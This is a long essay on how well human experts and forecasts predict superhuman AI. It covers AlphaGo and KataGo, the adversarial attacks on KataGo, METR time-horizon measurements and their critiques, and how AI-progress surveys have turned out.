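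In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of his generation, four games to one. On move 37 of the second game it placed a stone diagonally above one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. Players often make this kind of move on the fourth line, but on the fifth it normally gives the opponent too much territory along the side. Michael Redmond, a commentator who held the highest professional rank, called it a very strange move. His co-commentator Chris Garlock thought it was a mistake. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo the previous October, was puzzled at first but came to think it beautiful. Lee took more than ten minutes to reply, and AlphaGo won the game.

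AlphaGo's developers later found that the network trained on human games had given about a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play the move. So AlphaGo contained a good model of human players, but that model would have been almost useless for predicting this move. AlphaGo played it because its search rated the resulting position highly.

In the fourth game, Lee played move 78, which AlphaGo had also assigned a probability of 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo responded badly and lost. Experts remember both moves because they were so unusual, which makes the moves poor evidence of how often experts can predict a program's ordinary moves.

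### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, learned only by playing against itself. To see what difference human examples made, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a second network with the same design to imitate human players (*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, 2017). They then tested both networks on professional games.

The network trained to imitate human players predicted about 54 per cent of professionals' moves, and the self-taught network about 49 per cent. But after a day of training, the self-taught network was beating the imitating one. After three days, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

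Someone who knew only the two accuracies would probably have picked the wrong winner. The difference in accuracy was also small for such a large difference in strength. A bigger self-taught network, trained for 40 days, was stronger still and predicted about 51 per cent of the professionals' moves, so the gain in strength had not made its play less like theirs.

The evidence from AlphaGo Zero partly supports both sides. The program had never seen a human game, yet it agreed with professionals about half the time, so their moves contained a lot of information about good play. But its other moves included enough improvements to make it far stronger than the professionals, whose games could not show which of those moves were improvements. It also learned in an unusual order. People teach beginners early on about ladders, long zigzag sequences that capture stones, but AlphaGo Zero learned them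 only late in its training.

Programs that imitate human players differ from the strongest programs largely because developers train them on different data. Monroe and colleagues trained one basic design on human games to produce Maia-3, which imitates human players. They also trained that design on an engine's games against itself, which made Leela more than 100 rating points stronger.

### Predicting the score

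Chess players have long had a way to forecast results that does not involve moves at all. The Elo rating system gives each player a number based on past results. If one player's rating is $d$ points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}},$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. With a gap of 400 points, this is $1/(1 + 0.1) \approx 0.91$. With a gap of 800, it is $1/(1 + 0.01) \approx 0.99$.

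Carlsen's highest rating was 2882, according to CNRS News' *How Should Chess Players Be Rated?* (2017), and Regan lists Stockfish 16 at 3544. The gap of 662 points gives Stockfish an expected score of about 0.98. This estimate is rough because engine ratings come mostly from games against other engines, and the two scales may not be comparable.

AlphaGo Zero provides a better check, because its developers rated all their programs on the same scale. In a tournament with five seconds per move, the 40-day version was rated 5185, and AlphaGo Master, an earlier program that had beaten many top professionals, was rated 4858. The formula gives AlphaGo Zero an expected score of 0.87. The two programs then played 100 games with two hours per side, and AlphaGo Zero won 89. The formula's forecast was within a few points of the actual score, even though no human could have predicted most of the moves.

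Measuring how much each mistake worsens a player's position, instead of counting matching moves, can also help predict results. Jean-Marc Alliot, a computer scientist, had Stockfish evaluate over two million positions from games played by world champions. He used these evaluations to estimate how often each champion made mistakes of various sizes, then simulated matches between them. CNRS News reports that his method predicted the results of real matches better than Elo ratings did.

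### What experts learned afterwards

Lee later said that the match had made him question human creativity, and that "AlphaGo made me realize that I must study Go more." Other professionals seem to have reacted the same way. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to compare 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021 with the best moves the program could find. The quality of the professionals' moves changed fairly little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016.

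Professionals seem to have learned something more general than a list of the programs' moves to memorise. About 40 per cent of the moves in the data matched KataGo's choice, but when Shin and colleagues looked at the other 60 per cent separately, those had improved too. Moves later in the game had also improved, although by move 21 nearly every game had reached a sequence that nobody had played before.

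Professional Go players also became better at trying new moves. Shin and colleagues identified the first move in each game that departed from all earlier games. Before the superhuman programs, these moves scored about 0.6 points lower on the researchers' quality index than other moves. Afterwards, the difference was about 0.1. The study covers only the first 60 moves of each game and can't rule out that other changes in professional Go around 2016 caused the improvement, but the timing is consistent with the programs being the cause.

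Experts can get better at predicting a superhuman program by learning from it, as four grandmasters did after studying AlphaZero's analysis of selected chess positions. Schut and colleagues (2025) chose the positions by searching AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that distinguished the plans it chose from those it rejected. They kept the patterns that were rare in human games and that another network could learn from examples.

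Carlson's Go data allow a less direct comparison, which shows a smaller change. Professionals chose the search's favourite move in 33 per cent of positions in 2014–15 and 36 per cent in 2025. The programs influenced people's choice of openings far more than this suggests, but professionals had already found most of the moves they share with the program by themselves. Chess play also improved over a long period. Chessdom's *Gukesh vs Ding Liren is the most precise World Championship* (2024) reports that, by Stockfish's evaluation, play in world championship matches became more accurate between 1886 and 2024. Most of that period came before strong engines.

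Today's top chess players prepare with engines, so they know many of the best moves before the game starts. *Game Intelligence* (2023) notes that these moves often lead to draws because both players know them. A modern grandmaster's agreement with an engine therefore comes partly from memory. Someone facing a new kind of superhuman system would have no such preparation, so Go professionals in early 2016 are probably a better comparison.

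### When the stronger program loses

Predicting who would win failed badly in one case. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It practised against a fixed copy of KataGo until it found a weakness, and then won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The program played Go so poorly otherwise that human amateurs could easily beat it.

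The attack relies on the rule that Go players capture stones by surrounding them. The attacker builds a small group, lets KataGo surround it, and then surrounds KataGo's stones from the outside. KataGo's stones form a ring with the attacker's stones both inside and outside it, but KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save. Giving KataGo more time to search made the attack less successful but did not stop it.

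The method is simple enough for people to use. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned it and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program on an online server, without computer help during the games.

Elo ratings can't represent these results, in which amateurs beat the attacker, KataGo beats the amateurs, and the attacker beats KataGo, because no ranking of the three players fits them. Elo gives each player a single number, so the first two results imply that KataGo should beat the attacker even more easily than it beats the amateurs. If the attacker's rating were 1,500 points below KataGo's, its expected score against KataGo would be about 0.0002.

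Expert play would have been no better a guide. Professionals judging by their own play would have expected KataGo to rescue the ring, because a competent human would have seen the danger. KataGo's self-play had included too few positions of this kind. A program that is superhuman on average can still make a mistake in a rare position that a competent human would avoid, and neither the program's record nor an expert's own play shows where to look for one.

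KataGo's developers responded by adding such positions to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested this defence and two others: repeatedly training the program against new attackers, and replacing its network with one of a different design. Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood an attacker newly trained to beat it. Most of the attacks that worked reliably were variations on the same ring.

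Ratings still predict the results of most games well, because ordinary opponents don't get thousands of practice games against a frozen copy of a program. They are much less reliable when an opponent has the time and motive to search for a weakness. For example, a bank that knows how well an AI system detects fraud by ordinary criminals can't assume the system will do as well against criminals who can test their methods on a copy.

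### Differences from work outside games

Even KataGo's strangest opponents could make only legal moves, and everyone knew their goal was to win. The payroll company doesn't have a complete list of its system's options and can't be certain of the system's goal. Knowing an engine's goal helps experts even when they fail to predict a move, because they can safely assume that a baffling move is an attempt to win and work backwards from that to explain it.

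Chess and Go players can also see the whole board, so if an expert and an engine choose different moves, they have judged the same information differently. At work, an AI system may have read files that a human engineer has never opened, or it may not know that the manager changed the deadline by phone that morning. Either difference could make the system's choice hard to predict, even if the two were equally skilled.

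## Whether tasks that are hard for experts are hard for machines

An Elo rating predicts a chess program's results well because it is based on the program's games against other rated players. Nobody keeps such records for office work, so a company that wants to know whether an AI system will manage a particular job needs another way to estimate the job's difficulty for the system. The obvious way is to look at how hard skilled people find the job. If an engineer can fix one fault in a payroll program in ten minutes but needs two days for another, most people would expect an AI system to do better on the first.

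METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, built a scale on the expectation that tasks hard for experts are also hard for machines. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the *time horizon*, the length of task that a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length means the time a skilled person needs, not the time the system takes. AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

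### From hours to a horizon

Kwa and colleagues began with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from a list of four files, takes a person about three seconds. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster.

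METR paid professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt most of the tasks, and timed them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If three engineers succeed in 1, 2 and 4 hours, the length is $(1 \times 2 \times 4)^{1/3} = 2$ hours. The ordinary average would be higher, at 2 hours 20 minutes, because the slowest time affects it more.

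The researchers then ran each AI system about eight times on each task and fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the system's chance of completing a task of length $t$. The fitting procedure chooses $h$ and $b$ separately for each system. When $t = h$, $p(t)$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50 per cent time horizon. The slope $b$ determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

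Suppose a system has a horizon of 27 hours. It reaches 80 per cent success where $(t/h)^b = 1/4$, which means at $t = h/4^{1/b}$. The table gives the results for two illustrative slopes:

| Success rate | Task length if $b = 1$ | Task length if $b = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 6.75 hours | 2.7 hours |
| 99% | 16 minutes | 46 seconds |

Both systems have the same headline figure, but a company that needs reliable work could give the first one much longer jobs. In the 2025 paper the 80 per cent horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50 per cent ones, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.77 and 1. METR doesn't report 99 per cent horizons. It would need many more very short tasks to measure them, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

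The 80 per cent figure comes from the same two-parameter curve, so it is not a separate measurement. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) pointed out that if a system improves only on the long tasks it usually fails, the fitted curve can flatten and the system's 80 per cent horizon can fall. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* argues that the 80 per cent horizons are wrong by about a factor of ten.

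### How well expert time predicts success

The method depends on expert time being related to how hard a task is for AI systems. Kwa and colleagues compared the logarithm of expert time on each task with the average success rate of all the systems they tested. The $R^2$ was about 0.8, so expert time accounted for roughly four fifths of the variation in success rate between tasks. This is some of the best evidence that expert performance can help predict the behaviour of AI systems, at least whether they will succeed at a task.

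The figure is high partly because the tasks range from one second to 30 hours, a factor of more than 100,000. Almost any sensible measure of difficulty would separate a three-second question from a day's programming, just as body length predicts weight very well across animals from mice to elephants but much less well among adult men. Task length would be far less help to a company choosing which of two afternoon-long jobs to give an AI system. Kwa and colleagues note that tasks of the same length vary widely in how difficult they are for AI systems.

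METR found this variation in GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a 50 per cent success rate mostly reflects differences between tasks rather than chance. If GPT-5 failed a two-hour task, it would often have failed again on another attempt.

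Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern in a larger set of METR's data. If a system's chance of success depended only on a task's length, and each run were independent, all of a system's runs on a task should have had the same result about 60 per cent of the time. They did so 83 per cent of the time, so something about the task other than its length affected the result.

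These differences between tasks also make it hard to say why success falls with length. Perhaps a system has a constant chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of human work. Its success rate would then be $2^{-t/h}$, and a system with a 27-hour horizon would have an 80 per cent horizon of 8.7 hours, only about three times shorter. METR's systems fell off more gradually than that. But the constant-chance explanation could still be right if the chance differed from task to task. Suppose the rate of fatal mistakes, $\lambda$, follows an exponential distribution with mean $1/h$ across tasks. The average success rate is then

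$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\, h e^{-h\lambda}\, d\lambda = \frac{1}{1 + t/h},$$

which is exactly METR's curve with $b = 1$. A good fit to the curve therefore can't tell us whether a system gets worse as it works or simply meets more hard tasks among the long ones. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), which reanalyses METR's runs to see what they can reveal about this, has to assume that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks.

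The choice of curve doesn't matter much for some purposes. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both METR's curve and an exponential one to AI systems' results on a collection of mathematical programming problems. The systems' ranking was nearly the same with both curves, and the horizons were similar. The paper recommends treating the horizons as summaries of one set of problems, since they depend on who supplied the times and which problems the set includes.

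### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder by the same amount. Going from 2 minutes to 4 should reduce the odds of success by the same factor as going from 2 hours to 4. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems by letting the data determine the shape of the relation:

$$\log\frac{p_j(t)}{1 - p_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

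Here $\alpha_j$ is the ability of system $j$, and $f$ converts human time into difficulty for AI systems. METR assumes that $f$ is a straight line, while Nguyen and Fithian require only that it never decrease.

The fitted $f$ was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. On average, a task that took people half an hour was hardly any harder for the AI systems than one that took two minutes. Tasks within that range still differed a lot in difficulty, but the time people took barely predicted which were hard. This may be because people spend much of a 20-minute task reading instructions and typing, which add little difficulty for an AI system.

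METR groups similar tasks into 79 families. To check whether the new shape was a real improvement, Nguyen and Fithian split these families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Their curves did better than the straight-line version on all twelve measures they used, mostly because they better predicted the results of systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

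The horizon is a poor measure of progress when it falls in the flat stretch, where success rates barely change with task length. Suppose a system completes 52 per cent of two-minute tasks and 48 per cent of half-hour tasks, so its horizon is between the two lengths. If its success rate rises by three percentage points on all tasks, it completes 51 per cent of the half-hour tasks, and its horizon passes 30 minutes. The horizon may have grown several times over, although the system fails nearly as often as before. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, so this problem affects comparisons between it and the systems that came soon after.

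It matters less for the strongest systems, whose horizons are well above 30 minutes and are nearly the same under either method. But Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the straight line should continue for tasks longer than the current ones. If there were another flat stretch between, say, two days and two weeks, a small improvement could look like a very large one, and a steep stretch could make real progress look like no progress.

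Nguyen and Fithian also found that the ability scores $\alpha_j$, simply rescaled rather than converted into hours, matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly ($R^2$ = 0.996), and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's numbers may therefore be a good measure of general ability on these tasks even where they are a doubtful measure of time. They can be used fairly confidently to compare two systems, but a four-hour horizon is a weaker basis for handing over every job that takes an engineer four hours.

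### Whose hours

Experts also differ in how long they take. METR tested AI systems on a small set of real problems from its own software and found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to solve them as the people who maintained the code. The AI systems did about as well as the contractors' times would have predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times would have.

If the person who wrote the payroll program's text-handling library can fix the crash in five minutes, a contractor might need 25 to 90 minutes. The repair would then be well within the reach of a system with a one-hour horizon or somewhat beyond it, depending on whom the company timed. METR advises people to think of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. Contractors seem to be the better comparison for AI systems because both work without knowledge of the code's history.

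The times also leave out people who failed. Of the 558 human attempts at tasks other than the very short ones, only 286 succeeded, and METR calculated task lengths from those alone. If one engineer solves a problem in three hours and four others give up, METR's length for the task is three hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong in November, found that accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. If the human times were wrong by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

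The speed of progress was much less sensitive, and the doubling time for horizons changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. This is because if every task really takes twice as long as METR thinks, every system's true horizon is also twice the published one. A rise from 1 hour to 8 becomes a rise from 2 hours to 16, which is still three doublings in the same number of months.

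If the error in the human times grows with the length of the task, it changes the estimated doubling time. Suppose METR gave its hardest tasks to its best engineers, so that the one-hour tasks take an ordinary professional one hour but the eight-hour tasks take 16. Progress from the one-hour tasks to the eight-hour tasks is then four doublings instead of three, and the doubling time is a quarter shorter than it seemed. ErnestScribbler identified this as a bias that the public data can't rule out, and asked METR for the information needed to test it.

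Estimated time horizons also depend on the choice of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and corrected many of the old ones. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Estimates mostly fell for older systems and rose for newer ones, so the estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. The two sets share 155 tasks, as *Within-task hazards of AI agents* points out, so the estimates would probably have differed more if METR had used an entirely new set.

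As systems solve more of the tasks, estimates of their time horizons depend more on the remaining failures and on the details of the analysis. METR (2026) reported in a March note that correcting one mistake in its curve-fitting had reduced recent systems' horizons by up to 20 per cent, and earlier systems' by less. Exact figures are therefore less certain than they sound. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the method's developers, uses the example of Claude Opus 4.5 having a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes. METR revised that to 5 hours 20 minutes the same month, with an uncertainty range from under 3 hours to over 12.

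### Other kinds of work

METR chose tasks that come with complete instructions and that a computer can score, and most jobs are not like that. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the use of METR's chart of rising horizons to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR itself says an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a system can automate a job. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

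Some of this variation appears even within software. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the system works or whether a resource is limited. Among tasks of the same length, AI systems did worse on the messier ones, but their success was rising at about the same rate on messy tasks as on tidy ones.

In other fields, the time a task takes people can be a much weaker guide to whether AI systems succeed at it. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own attempt to extend the method to questions about videos, where the two were only weakly related. They also cite Mertens and colleagues, who found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. With video, this may be because a person can have to watch for an hour to find one obvious event, and then answer in seconds.

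*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests AI agents on 108 tasks in which they operate ordinary computer programs. Two people judged how long each task would take and chose a range, such as 10 to 30 minutes. The researchers took the midpoint of each range and then the geometric mean of the two midpoints. If one person chose 10 to 30 minutes and the other 2 to 5 hours, the midpoints would be 20 and 210 minutes and the task would count as

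$$\sqrt{20 \times 210} \approx 65 \text{ minutes},$$

a length that neither of them thought likely. The scale is therefore rougher than METR's, which uses a clock for most tasks.

The researchers then sorted the tasks into five groups by length, from under 45 minutes to as long as six hours, and calculated each agent's success rate in each group. A task counted as a success only if the agent met every scoring checkpoint. The groups contain only 17 to 25 tasks, so one extra success raises an agent's rate by 4 to 6 percentage points. A flat stretch like the one between 2 and 30 minutes would not show up, because it would fall entirely inside the shortest group.

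Comparisons based on companies' own work suggest that METR's tasks overstate what AI systems can do. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports calculations by the writer and investor Ramez Naam. Naam used data that Google DeepMind and OpenAI published about tasks their employees gave to AI systems, and put the horizon at 80 per cent success at about 9 minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as high, or roughly 5 and 11 hours. Employees' tasks are less clearly specified than METR's, and the people who know a company's code best would do them quickly, so some of this gap may again reflect the difference between maintainers and contractors, although it would take a large error to explain all of it.

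A method called BRIDGE infers how long people would need for a task from how well AI systems do on it. If systems do about as well on a new task as on tasks that take people four hours, BRIDGE gives it a length of four hours. This is much cheaper than hiring engineers, and for ordinary software tasks it may often be close enough. But its accuracy is limited by the strength of the link between human time and machine difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found almost no link for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, so a system's results on these tasks would fit nearly any length in that range. Lengths obtained this way also can't serve as evidence that human time predicts machine success, because the method assumes that it does.

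### Judgement without an answer key

By May 2026 METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, because the best systems could do most of its tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported results on a new set of harder tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The best public systems had horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, AI systems usually matched or outperformed the skilled people METR tested.

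Faisal calls this a week's work in the headline, though 27 hours is closer to three and a half ordinary working days. The figure covers only tasks where a program can check the answer. METR had also added tasks where success is a matter of judgement. In one, AI systems had to design a test of AI ability that METR could use in its own research, and METR's staff rated the designs.

According to Faisal, the staff judged none of the designs good enough to use, yet they placed Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", when a year earlier every system had been clearly below it. Both statements could be true if the bar was lower than what METR would need for a test it meant to run. Either way, the ratings suggest that the systems were improving and that the best was near the bar. Faisal adds that AI systems were also worse than people at rating philosophical arguments, one of the five tasks METR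 (2026) used in September to test Opus 5.5 before release.

So the same system could do several days' worth of programming and still be unreliable at something a METR researcher does as part of the job. A time horizon measured on checkable tasks would not have predicted this. Developers can use reinforcement learning millions of times on any task that a program can score, but they have no comparable supply of rewards for good judgement about what is worth testing. This may explain why the time experts need predicts AI performance best on tasks whose answers are easy to check. However, METR has only a few judgement tasks, so it can't say much about how quickly systems will improve at them.

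Some kinds of judgement can be scored, and on at least one of them an AI system has outperformed experts. *TasteVal* tests how well AI systems choose experiments for eight open-ended research tasks, with a fixed coding agent carrying the experiments out. Systems are more efficient if they learn more from the same amount of computing. In October 2026, Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts. If the best expert's experiments needed 100 hours of computing to reach some result, Opus 5.5's would need about 43. AI systems' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

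As few as two of the 24 experts may have attempted some tasks, so the best researcher in the field might have done considerably better than the "best expert" here. Still, a system that could not reliably design a test for METR was already better than these researchers at choosing experiments, a skill that people often expect to remain human after programming is automated, so "judgement" is evidently too broad a category to forecast from.

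### Beyond the best expert

Measuring a time horizon requires people who can do the tasks, and they are already scarce at the upper end of METR's scale. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. Faisal reports that most of the times in the new set are also estimates. Timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work even if nobody failed, and many people fail at tasks this long.

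Such an estimate can be reasonable. An engineer who has built three similar programs can probably say whether a fourth would take a week or a month. But if no person has ever finished a task, nobody can check the estimate, and there may be no correct answer. Someone who can jump over a bar at 1.5 metres can't clear one at 2.5 metres by taking more time. Similarly, a task may depend on an idea that an expert would never have, however many hours they spent on it.

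A time horizon can't separate Vinge's two kinds of superhuman mind, because the difference between them would appear only on tasks that no engineer can finish, and those tasks have no measured length.

Letting teams attempt the tasks would extend the scale somewhat, because a team can do things that none of its members can do alone. But it would also make a task's length harder to define. METR excludes work that splits easily into independent parts, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. For a project that takes ten specialists a year, someone would have to decide whether the length is one year, ten years or the time a single person would need to learn all ten specialities and do the work.

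*TasteVal* avoids part of this difficulty by comparing results instead of hours. Its ratio still has a meaning when the system is better than every person tested, because the human attempts only have to provide a fixed point of comparison. This works as long as the system and the expert are aiming at the same measurable result, but not for results that no expert reached.

Neither kind of number is enough to predict how a system will behave. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI system. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of its failures, and o1 did so in only 2. But o1 gave up too early in 16, compared with 8 for GPT-4. The tasks o1 failed were harder, so this isn't a clean comparison of the two systems. Still, an engineer watching GPT-4 would have needed to stop it repeating failed actions, while one watching o1 would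 more often have needed to tell it to keep going. No one could have worked out that difference from the time horizons on METR's chart.

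## How forecasts of AI ability made in human terms have turned out

Before anyone measured time horizons, one way to estimate when machines would match human workers was to ask AI researchers. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues wrote in May and June 2016 to all 1,634 authors from the previous year's NIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. They asked random subsets of the respondents when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, such as folding laundry as well as the best humans or writing a high-school essay.

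Grace and colleagues also asked when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Taken together, the answers gave a 50% chance of this within 45 years. Other respondents were asked the same question about occupations instead of tasks, and the figure was 122 years. A machine that can do every task can do every job, so the 77-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view and were reacting to the wording. Respondents also expected their own job, AI research, to be automated far later than the work of surgeons or truck drivers. The median estimate was 80 years among those who had studied in Europe and 124 among those who had studied in North America.

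### Scoring the milestones

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander checked the 32 milestones in 2023, and the researchers' forecasts looked remarkably good. Six of their median dates were too early and six too late. Only one result fell outside their 90 per cent intervals, because they had been too confident that AI would soon beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds.

Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, with the same wording and mostly new respondents, whose forecasts were much less accurate. By 2023 AI had reached nine milestones earlier than their median forecasts and none later, and eight of the nine fell outside their 90 per cent intervals. ChatGPT reached five of the milestones about three months after the survey closed, although the respondents had expected them to take between four and ten years. They also gave future dates for things AI had already done, such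 as winning at poker.

| Milestone | 2016 median | 2022 median | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021–22 | 2027 | not by 2023 |
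| Prove new theorems of top-journal difficulty | 2066 | 2037 | 2026 |

Alexander suspects that respondents were mostly reporting how hard a task sounded. In his view, they gave easy-sounding tasks about three years, medium ones five to ten, and hard ones about fifty, regardless of when they were surveyed. The second survey took place six years after the first, and its date for the typical milestone was three years later. If Alexander is right, the 2016 group was partly lucky, because AI happened to reach the medium-sounding tasks about when they had guessed. The 2022 group was also bad at ranking the tasks, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between how soon they expected AI to manage a task and how soon it did.

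Alexander's scoring stops in 2023, and the last row of the table makes the 2016 survey look worse. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics by October 2026, 40 years earlier than the 2016 survey's median forecast. The 2022 group's forecast was closer, but still off by 11 years.

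Newer surveys gave earlier dates for AI in general. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the median year for machines outperforming people at every task was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 one. But progress in mathematics still surprised researchers. In December 2024, the median forecast from more than a thousand of them was that AI would solve an open problem of the kind on the Millennium Prize list, where each problem carries a million-dollar reward, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the listed problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

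### Expert panels and superforecasters

Perhaps AI researchers are not practised at forecasting. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, puts the same questions to AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have an exceptional record of predicting geopolitical events. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the median expert gave AI a 60 per cent chance of solving a Millennium problem, or substantially helping to, by 2040. That is much closer than 2054, and even an early success wouldn't refute a 60 per cent forecast. But most of the panel's forecasts were far more conservative than those of the heads of AI companies.

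Todd, who is on the panel, compared its forecasts with what happened. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers, he had forecast a score of 32 per cent by the end of 2026, higher than most forecasts. AI systems scored 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, that experts underestimated it somewhat less, and that only company leaders were mostly too optimistic. Developments the leaders predicted in six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

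These questions favour areas where AI improved fastest, and developers work hard to raise benchmark scores. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or GDP. Superforecasters' record relative to experts was also better in an older tournament. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, collected forecasts from 169 people on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

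### Cotra's forecast for 2026

On 14 January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted the time horizon AI systems would reach by the end of the year, meaning the length of software task they would complete half the time. The best system at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by December. Because progress might have sped up recently, she raised her median to 24 hours, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles.

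Seven weeks later Cotra called her forecast much too conservative. METR had estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with ten months of the year left. The horizon would reach 32 hours by December if it doubled every seven months, roughly the long-run rate, and about 60 hours if it doubled every 131 days, METR's estimate for the period since 2023. Cotra's new guess was over 100 hours.

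The 12-hour figure alone was a weak reason for such a large change, since its 95 per cent interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra also looked at the 19 software tasks in METR's set that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once, including four reliably. Given those results, it seems unlikely that AI systems would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December.

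In November Kinniment and colleagues put the time horizon of the best public systems at up to 27 hours, very close to Cotra's January median and about a quarter of her March guess. But her forecasts can't be compared directly with this estimate, because the November update added tasks that take people far longer, and more open-ended ones, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes. Cotra's guess was about the time horizon on the old kind of task, which she had warned METR might be unable to measure by December.

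The choice of tasks can affect the measured time horizon more than a year of progress does. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that time horizons on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check are around 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. Its author had expected a factor of about four. By that estimate, AI systems' time horizons on the easily checked tasks would already have been past 100 hours.

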